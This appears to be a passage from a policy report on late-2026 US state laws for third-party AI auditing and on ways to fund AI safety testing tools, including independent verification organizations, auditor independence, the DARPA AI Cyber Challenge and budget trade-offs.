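There is a good case for spending the money on measurement, because the government delayed certifying processes partly for lack of settled standards. A public laboratory can also publish methods that every assurance firm can use. But better methods do not give companies a reason to buy checks. GOV.UK Verify had approved suppliers too, but it struggled because few departments wanted to use them.

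### California

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 covers independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 covers AI auditors in general. Neither law requires any company to have an audit.

The first law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them by 1 January 2028. Applicants will describe their qualifications and the tests they plan to use. The agency will consider whether they have enough expertise, manage conflicts of interest, and stay free of control by the companies they assess. The law sets no date for designating the first IVO.

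If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Earlier versions of the bill would have protected companies much more. The first version about AI would have made certification a defense against claims for injury or property damage. The next would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators later dropped that presumption too.

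Either version would probably have created strong demand. It could also have attracted companies that wanted legal protection more than scrutiny, just as dubious websites were more eager than others to buy security certificates.

The second law creates a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering. A covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the main rules:

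- Auditors may not check their own work, or audit a company if they have an interest in it that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.
- Someone who had a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months may not work on its audit.
- Auditors may not seek a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version also stopped them from joining it for 12 months afterwards.
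- The report must explain what the auditor was unable to assess, and the auditor must keep the evidence for ten years.

Licensed accountants can meet most of these requirements by following their own profession's rules.

The auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law does not require either of them to publish it. A customer may therefore learn only that the auditor is on the registry. Like the registry in the US trusted identities program, this one relies on auditors' descriptions of themselves, but it has stronger enforcement because anyone can report misconduct and the agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules.

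California legislators have often proposed mandatory audits and then removed them. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives several examples. One version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced models, would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety plans. The final law makes them publish and follow the plans but does not require the audit. The committee suggests the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards. If the committee is right, the registry could make mandatory audits easier to pass later.

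### Connecticut and Virginia

Connecticut's law gives companies a small legal advantage. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot program that takes effect in October 2027 and ends in March 2031. The pilot works in four steps:

1. An organisation applies to the state's consumer protection department. It says which harms it will check for, what level of risk is acceptable, and how it will measure that risk.
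2. The department approves up to five applicants as IVOs.
3. A developer can ask one of them to verify its model. If the developer makes a material change to the model, the IVO must reassess it and suspend the verification if necessary.
4. If someone sues the developer for injury or property damage, it can use the verification as evidence, provided that the harm is one the IVO checked for.

The developer loses this right if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO had required. It also cannot use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. The law does not make courts presume that a verified model was safe, so the advantage may be modest. A company could probably ask a court to consider an ordinary audit too.

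The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, at most 15 months after it starts. By then, the department may know how many developers joined and what the IVOs charged. It is unlikely to know whether verification made models safer or affected lawsuits, since a lawsuit can only follow an injury and can take years to reach a verdict. The law provides no dedicated money and requires the department to run the program "within available appropriations".

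Unusually, applicants define acceptable risk themselves. This lets the state compare several approaches, but an IVO could attract customers by proposing an easy target. The department can reject such an application if its staff know enough to recognise the problem. It can also withdraw an IVO's approval after a verified model causes a harm that better methods would have prevented.

Virginia has only ordered a study of independent verification organizations (IVOs). The General Assembly's *Chapter 426* required a legislative commission to examine whether IVOs would be feasible, what they would cost, and whether usable measures of risk exist. If the commission recommended a framework, it also had to consider whether a state agency could license IVOs. Its report was due on 1 November 2026.

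### Illinois

The Illinois law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, applies to large-model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must write, publish and follow a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. Starting in 2028, they must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law.

According to the California committee's analysis, the auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit. The lead auditor signs the report, which must describe significant failures to comply, assess the developer's internal controls, explain how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, and name the people involved. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can see the full report, while the public gets a high-level summary on the developer's website.

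The audit mainly tests whether a company complies with the law and follows its own plan. A developer that promises little may pass more easily than one that promises a lot, so a good result would not show that its models are safe. But it would give the state some evidence about whether companies do what they publicly say.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. They may want the public to trust them, or prefer audits to stricter rules. Large companies can also easily afford the cost, and the revenue threshold exempts smaller developers.

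### Why a company would buy a check

| Place | Who must have an audit | Other reasons to buy a check | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Nobody under the roadmap | Reputation | Professional scheme still in preparation |
| California | Nobody under the two new laws | Reputation, some weight in lawsuits | IVO criteria by January 2028, auditor registry by January 2029 |
| Connecticut | Nobody under the pilot | Reputation, evidence in some private lawsuits | October 2027 to March 2031 |
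| Virginia | Nobody | None yet | Study due November 2026 |
| Illinois | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Reputation | Audits from 2028 |

Reputation is the weakest of these reasons. It works when customers ask for a check and can tell a good one from a bad one, but the British roadmap exists partly because customers cannot tell the difference. Connecticut's legal advantage should appeal most to companies that expect injury claims, such as makers of health or companion products, and would do very little for a business that sells invoice-sorting software.

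A legal requirement creates the most reliable demand for audits, but the Illinois law covers only a few large companies. Their business may support a few specialist auditors without creating a broader market that a hospital or small bank could use. The law may still be worthwhile, because failures at these companies could do the most damage.

### The arguments over IVOs

The main advocate of IVOs is Fathom, an American nonprofit that sponsored SB 813. It says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers. Under its model, the state sets safety goals and competing private experts decide how to test for them. Companies join voluntarily and get a seal of approval and some help in court.

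Fathom argues that governments lack the technical staff to oversee AI directly, and that private experts can update their tests faster than legislators can change a law. It presents the model as an alternative to both "command and control" regulation and companies policing themselves. In May 2026, more than a year before the Connecticut pilot was due to start, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, called it "the proof of concept the country has been waiting for".

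The argument about speed is fairly strong. Tests of advanced models go out of date quickly, and it took years to settle what the Orange Book's criteria meant. Fathom's comparison with financial auditing and product safety marks supports a voluntary scheme less well. The law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, and shops insist on marks such as UL's, so in both cases someone with power over the seller demands the check.

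Trade groups made several objections to the California bills:

- **Conflicting rules.** The Business Software Alliance said that California would add its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. TechNet, another industry group, pointed to separate IVO plans in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that companies could face incompatible definitions of best practice.
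- **Too little expertise.** The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version that created a seven-member commission to set standards. It said that seven people could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI.
- **No profession to rely on.** In a letter about AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and two other groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors with recognised credentials, a duty of confidentiality and consequences for misconduct.

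Legislators dealt with some of this. They dropped the commission, and AB 1405 created a registry with rules on conduct. SB 813 requires the agency to follow existing standards where practicable and to accept similar audits that companies have already had. Connecticut's evaluators must also propose ways for states to recognise each other's schemes, similar to the mutual recognition of Common Criteria certificates. Conflicting rules are a real risk, but trade groups have often made the same complaint about state laws that would cost their members money.

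Safety groups mostly supported SB 813, though some wanted it to go further. Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the governor would appoint most of the commission, and won a promise that legislative leaders would choose two members. Legislators later dropped the commission, including those two seats, and gave the work to an agency in the governor's administration, which is close to what Encode wanted to avoid.

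Some AI developers also say that voluntary checks are not enough. OpenAI supported both California laws but asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that governments should treat the most advanced models like airplanes. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test each model for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the government could block its release. Such rules could favor Anthropic, because large developers can afford tests that smaller rivals cannot. But they would also give Anthropic less control over when it releases its models, so self-interest does not fully explain the proposal.

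### Assessors inside the companies

While the states write their rules, two developers have agreed to give outsiders inside access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared these staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

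In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

These assessors can probably learn things that an annual audit would miss, because they see how staff work and can ask follow-up questions. But they have less power than bank examiners, who work for a public authority that can order a bank to change. The assessors can only report what they find. The companies also chose to invite them, and a later management could decline to renew the agreements. METR is in both groups, which helps it compare the two companies but also shows how few organisations can do this work.

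A company could use the power to redact to hide embarrassing findings as well as secrets. In June, Anthropic proposed rules for all large developers that address this, and the California committee summarises them. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted version of a company's risk report, then publish a review saying whether the company had good reasons for its redactions. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish criticism freely, including of how the company treated them. SB 813 covers redactions by the IVO itself, which must describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

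### When the audited company pays

Both California laws let auditors accept payment from the companies they check. An IVO may charge "reasonable market rates", but its fee may not depend on the result. In Illinois, the developer hires the auditor. Connecticut's law requires IVOs to have conflict-of-interest policies and lets developers choose among them.

A rule against paying for a particular result is useful but easy to get around, because a client who dislikes a result can hire someone else the next year. This tempts evaluators to please their clients, as it does laboratories under the Common Criteria.

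Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide strong evidence that this matters. The state required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In a two-year experiment that began in 2009, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the arrangement for about half of 473 factories, which they chose at random:

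1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it could not choose a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. A second team measured some of the emissions again to check the auditor's figures.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories they audited then reduced their pollution, which suggests that honest audits can change how factories behave.

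The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. AI audits also differ from pollution audits in ways that could make the problem better or worse. A second team can check a pollution reading by measuring smoke from the same chimney, but two experts may reasonably disagree about whether an AI company's safety controls are adequate. Because there are very few large AI developers, losing one as a client could ruin a specialist auditor. But these developers attract far more attention from journalists and researchers than a factory in Gujarat does, so an auditor that missed something serious could quickly lose its reputation.

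None of the state laws assigns auditors to companies or pays auditors from a common fund. Anthropic's proposals come closer, because they include government money or a pooled fund to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. Assigning auditors at random would be hard while so few organisations can audit an advanced model. Repeating a sample of audits would be easier to start with, though the state would need its own experts or a second auditor that does not hope to work for the same company.

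## How to fund AI safety tools: the choices in late 2026

Auditors who depend on the companies they check have a reason to be lenient, so some of the money for AI safety tools has to come from elsewhere. These tools include sets of tests, the software that runs them, and secure ways for outsiders to examine a model. Governments can pay for them in at least seven ways, each of which prevents one kind of failure but makes another more likely.

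| Instrument | How it works | Failure it guards against | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | Pays a team for a set piece of work | Nobody tries research that has no buyer yet | The tool dies when the grant ends |
| Cooperative agreement | A grant with regular agency reviews | Money keeps going to a weak project | The agency judges its own program kindly |
| Prize | Pays whoever does best in a contest | The funder backs the wrong team | Teams build for the contest instead of for users |
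| Advance purchase commitment | Promises to buy a product that meets a set target | Nobody builds because nobody has promised to buy | A badly written target produces the wrong product |
| Maintenance fund | Pays for fixes and updates | Tools that people rely on decay | Tools that nobody needs stay alive |
| Endowed foundation | Spends the income from invested money | One missed budget stops the work | A lot of money supports few tools |
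| Levy on developers | Charges the companies whose products need checking | Companies benefit without paying | The companies gain influence over the tool |

Ordinary grants may be too small and rigid for large tools. IFP's *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025) cites the standard American medical research grant, which pays one lead researcher about $600,000 over three to five years. It proposes block grants of $10 million to $50 million a year to whole institutions. These would be large enough, but an institution could still lose its grant.

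IFP recommends prizes and advance purchase commitments for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Researchers disagree about which methods will work, and the government would pay only if someone met its goals. But the government has to define those goals, which proved hard with the Orange Book. A promise to buy may also fail to attract other customers, as happened with the Clipper phones.

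An endowment protects a tool from yearly budget disputes like those that threatened the CVE list, but it needs a lot of capital. A foundation that spends 4% of its endowment each year needs £10 million to maintain a tool that costs £400,000 a year.

A levy needs no capital and charges the companies that create the need for checks. It works best when those companies cannot easily avoid it, as with NIST's fees for FIPS 140.

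### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest recent prize for this kind of tool was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the government's health research agency. It asked teams to build systems that find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final, and each received $2 million (DARPA, 2024). The top three finalists shared another $8.5 million.

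Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the contest using the teams' code and the organisers' records. The final worked like this:

1. The organisers hid 63 flaws in copies of real programs, such as curl and the network tool Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws themselves, so that AI models could not have seen them in training.
2. Each team's system ran on its own for about 143 hours, with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of AI credits.
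3. A system earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw, and up to six for a patch that fixed it without breaking the program.
4. Late answers earned less, and a high error rate reduced a team's score.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA compared this with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay people who report flaws. The comparison makes the systems look cheaper than they were, because the $152 leaves out two years of development and the prizes.

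The systems also found flaws the organisers had not planted. DARPA reported 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12. The success rate on planted flaws rose from 37% in the 2024 semifinal to 86% in the final. Some of that gain may come from improvements to the contest, because the organisers fixed problems the semifinal had exposed and held three unscored practice rounds.

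The scoring rewarded reliability. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary methods could find or fix about half of the planted flaws, and that a system which applied them reliably would have finished in the top three. Several teams' systems crashed or stopped submitting answers. Penalties for wrong answers dropped Theori, a security company, from second place to third, which cost it $1.5 million. Even the two best teams had 16% to 21% of their patches rejected as wrong.

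The rules were also meant to keep the tools from disappearing after the competition. Finalists had to publish their code, and the program helped them turn it into products, according to the winning team's *ATLANTIS* (2025). The winners told CyberScoop they would put most of their prize money into further development or look for ways to sell their systems. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* reports that DARPA and its partners also set aside $1.4 million for teams that could show they had put their technology into real critical infrastructure.

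This was not enough. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, examined all seven published systems more than six months after the final and found them largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. They gave three reasons:

- Each team had built its own version of the same supporting software, and would have to keep updating it alone.
- The systems relied on the contest's cloud setup, which the organisers had shut down. The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 cloud machines.
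- Each system was a single block, so nobody could combine one team's flaw finder with another's patcher.

Chin and colleagues may overstate the problem a little, because many of them belonged to the winning team and were presenting their own solution. According to their data, four of the seven teams had released a version or a guide for running their system on a single machine. But their solution shows that the technology was worth saving. After they moved Atlantis to a shared platform that runs on ordinary computers, it found ten previously unknown flaws, three of them serious, in eight projects.

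In April 2026, Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community* reported that the Open Source Security Foundation had accepted this platform as an early-stage project. It lists the benefits as mentoring, meetings and publicity. Chin said the contest's systems were difficult to use partly because of "the lack of long-term maintenance".

The contest was good at finding capable teams but much weaker at producing tools that others could use. Only $1.4 million of the $23.9 million in prizes described here, about 6%, was for real use. DARPA could have given teams more reason to build something others could run by making that share larger. Zhang and colleagues also suggest a separate contest for systems that a small team could afford, and planning with open-source developers from the start.

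### Current proposals

A proposal for a new tool should identify who will use it and who will pay for it after the initial funding ends. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), written for the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, proposed a research consortium led by DARPA and the National Science Foundation. AI companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return, they would get early use of the results, rights to sell them, and publicly funded researchers working on their problems.

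The consortium therefore has users, but the memo does not identify who would pay for it later. Kraprayoon expects companies to want secure AI because it helps them sell to regulated industries. He also suggests advance purchase commitments for tools with clear technical goals, which would provide at least a first buyer. He thinks agencies could start by moving 5% to 10% of their existing AI research money to this work.

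A bill in Congress would create a nonprofit foundation for NIST. House Science Committee Democrats' *The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act* (2024) compares it with the foundations that support the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy. The foundation could accept money from companies and charities and spend it on things NIST finds hard to do itself, such as large fellowship programs.

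The foundation proposed in the EPIC Act would directly benefit NIST and its AI center, but the foundation's income is uncertain. NIST could transfer between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year to it, according to PolicyRisk's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act*. Even the larger sum would pay for only three or four technical staff at IFP's estimate of $350,000 each. The rest of the foundation's money would have to come from donors, and some of the most likely are companies whose models NIST tests. IFP says the center would still need money from Congress for its core work. The bill has also made little progress. AIP's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025* lists no Senate action since the bill was introduced in April 2025.

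The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) gives the clearest answer to who pays. It proposes a new federal body that would accredit AI auditors, collect a fee from developers, and assign auditors to companies. The last two features resemble the arrangement that led pollution auditors in Gujarat to report more honestly. But joining would be voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out unless customers or regulators insisted on an audit from the clearinghouse.

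Another plan avoids developers' money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that research centers working for the Defense Department, including one run by MITRE, check the government's classified tests of AI models. The centers' contracts restrict outside work, so they have no financial stake in whether a model passes. But they depend on the government, which may have its own reasons to prefer a particular result.

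In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) proposes a Global Alignment Fund that governments would back "at least initially", but he does not say who would back it after that. An article in Tech Policy Press instead proposes a pooled fund for independent assessors, run by an outside organisation at arm's length from the companies.

| Proposal | Main users | Who pays later |
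|---|---|---|
| Research consortium | AI companies and agencies | Not named |
| NIST foundation | NIST and its AI center | Donors, with a small transfer from NIST |
| Evaluation clearinghouse | Auditors, developers and the public | Developers that choose to join |
| Defense research centers | Security agencies | Defense Department |
| Global Alignment Fund | Governments | Not named |
| Pooled fund | Independent assessors | AI companies |

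### A £20 million budget

Suppose a government has £20 million to spend over five years on tools for testing AI, and each tool costs £2 million to build and £0.4 million a year to maintain (these numbers are invented). If a program with budget *B* builds *n* tools, each costing *b* to build and *u* a year to maintain, the remaining money would maintain them for (*B* − *nb*) ÷ (*nu*) years.

| Tools built | Building cost | Left for upkeep | Yearly upkeep | Years covered |
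|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £20 million | Nothing | £4 million | 0 |
| 8 | £16 million | £4 million | £3.2 million | 1.25 |
| 6 | £12 million | £8 million | £2.4 million | 3.3 |
| 5 | £10 million | £10 million | £2 million | 5 |

Building ten tools would make a better announcement, but £4 million a year of upkeep would be unfunded from the day they were finished. Building five would leave enough money to maintain them for five years.

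The program also has to be able to keep the £10 million. If building takes two years and unspent money goes back to the treasury at the end of year five, the tools get three years of upkeep and lose the last £4 million. The program could avoid this by signing upkeep contracts early or giving the money to a foundation.

Buyers would change the comparison. Suppose that four in ten tools attract customers who pay their full upkeep:

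- **Ten tools.** Four carry on without public money. The other six need £2.4 million a year that nobody is paying.
- **Five tools.** Two carry on without public money. The reserve keeps the other three going for a little over eight years.

For eight years the government would have five working tools instead of four, and after that it would have two instead of four. If more than half of the tools found buyers, building ten would be better from the start. A government should therefore build more tools if it is confident about demand, and build fewer and keep a reserve if it is unsure.

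But the share of tools that find buyers also depends on upkeep, because customers are unlikely to pay for a tool that nobody has updated for a year. If two of the ten tools found buyers immediately, while half of well-maintained tools found them within five years, five well-maintained tools would on average produce slightly more survivors than the ten. Abandoned tools can also do harm if people keep using them.

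The program could also choose tools in stages, as DARPA did. It could spend £0.5 million on each of ten prototypes, then £1.5 million on finishing each of the best five. That would cost £12.5 million and leave enough to maintain the five finished tools for almost four years.

Auditors may soon become customers for publicly funded tools, because they need tests and secure access. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The six companies could easily afford the £4 million annual upkeep of all ten tools, about £670,000 per company. But the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

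Earlier forecasts of demand are a reason for caution. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, July 2024) described a "burgeoning demand" for AI assurance technology in Britain. Over a year later, the British government still thought the market too young to accredit its firms.

### Limits of the comparison with identity and encryption

Advanced AI differs from logins and encryption in ways that affect how governments should pay for tools.

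**There are few AI developers.** Most arguments about critical mass come from problems like getting thousands of websites to accept the same login. Six AI companies can agree on a plan in one meeting, so a subsidy to get them all to join may be unnecessary. But with so few customers, each has a lot of power over its suppliers. The comparison with logins works better for records of where pictures come from, since millions of people and many platforms would have to use them.

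**Tests age quickly.** AES has not needed replacing since 2001, but Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The Cyber Challenge's systems faced a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues note that general AI models became strikingly better at finding and fixing flaws in early 2026, only months after the final.

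If half of each tool needed rebuilding every year, annual upkeep would rise from £0.4 million to £1 million per tool. The £10 million reserve for five tools would then last two years instead of five. With three tools, the £14 million left from the £20 million budget would last more than four and a half years. Software for running tests, such as Inspect, should go out of date more slowly than the tests themselves, so it is a safer choice for a one-off grant.

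**The companies control access.** Anyone could download and attack the AES entries, but the most advanced AI models run on their developers' computers. According to another article in Tech Policy Press, evaluators without a relationship with the companies are often refused full access. A grant does not solve this problem. Fortune (2026) reports that under a European code of practice, developers should let outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks free of charge. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether access on a developer's own terms, such as Anthropic's, will lead to meaningful oversight. The closest precedent for a solution is probably the purchasing rule behind FIPS 140.

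These differences strengthen the case for lasting public funding over temporary seed funding. Tests that need constant replacement are a permanent cost, a market with six large customers is a poor source of independent income, and a testing team that developers trust is hard to replace. A government that withdraws after five years may lose that team, and with it the most useful result of its spending.

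### Could industry or charities do it better?

The best evidence for leaving the work to industry comes from the same field as the Cyber Challenge. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) describes Athena, a group of two dozen companies that uses AI to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The Linux Foundation has launched a similar group, Akrites. By June 2026 Athena had processed over 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects. The Cyber Challenge's finalists patched 12 real flaws, although they had only 143 hours and were mainly looking for planted ones.

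Industry has not solved every part of the problem. Volunteers have to check the reports that AI systems produce, and curl closed its rewards program after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers, as Chin and colleagues describe. Companies are trying different remedies:

- GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.
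- Anthropic sends unchecked reports, but only to projects that ask for them, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*.

These companies have good reasons to pay, because their own products contain open-source software, but much less reason to fund a test that might delay their next model. Kraprayoon similarly argues that companies will fix failures their customers notice, such as a chatbot that gives bad answers. He expects them to spend too little on understanding unexpected abilities, on defending against foreign governments, and on failures that involve many companies' AI agents at once, where it is unclear who would be liable.

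Charities have no AI models to sell and can often act faster than governments, but they have their own interests and critics. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has funded a lot of AI safety work. Even an honest evaluator can lose influence if officials think its donors have an agenda.

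Public funding has the same weakness when one government controls it, as the 2026 halt to the American testing center's reports showed. A charity could have kept publishing. The case for public money is stronger when it is fixed for several years and comes from more than one government, or when a charity or a levy pays part of the cost, because each payer would then find it harder to stop an unwelcome result by withdrawing its share.
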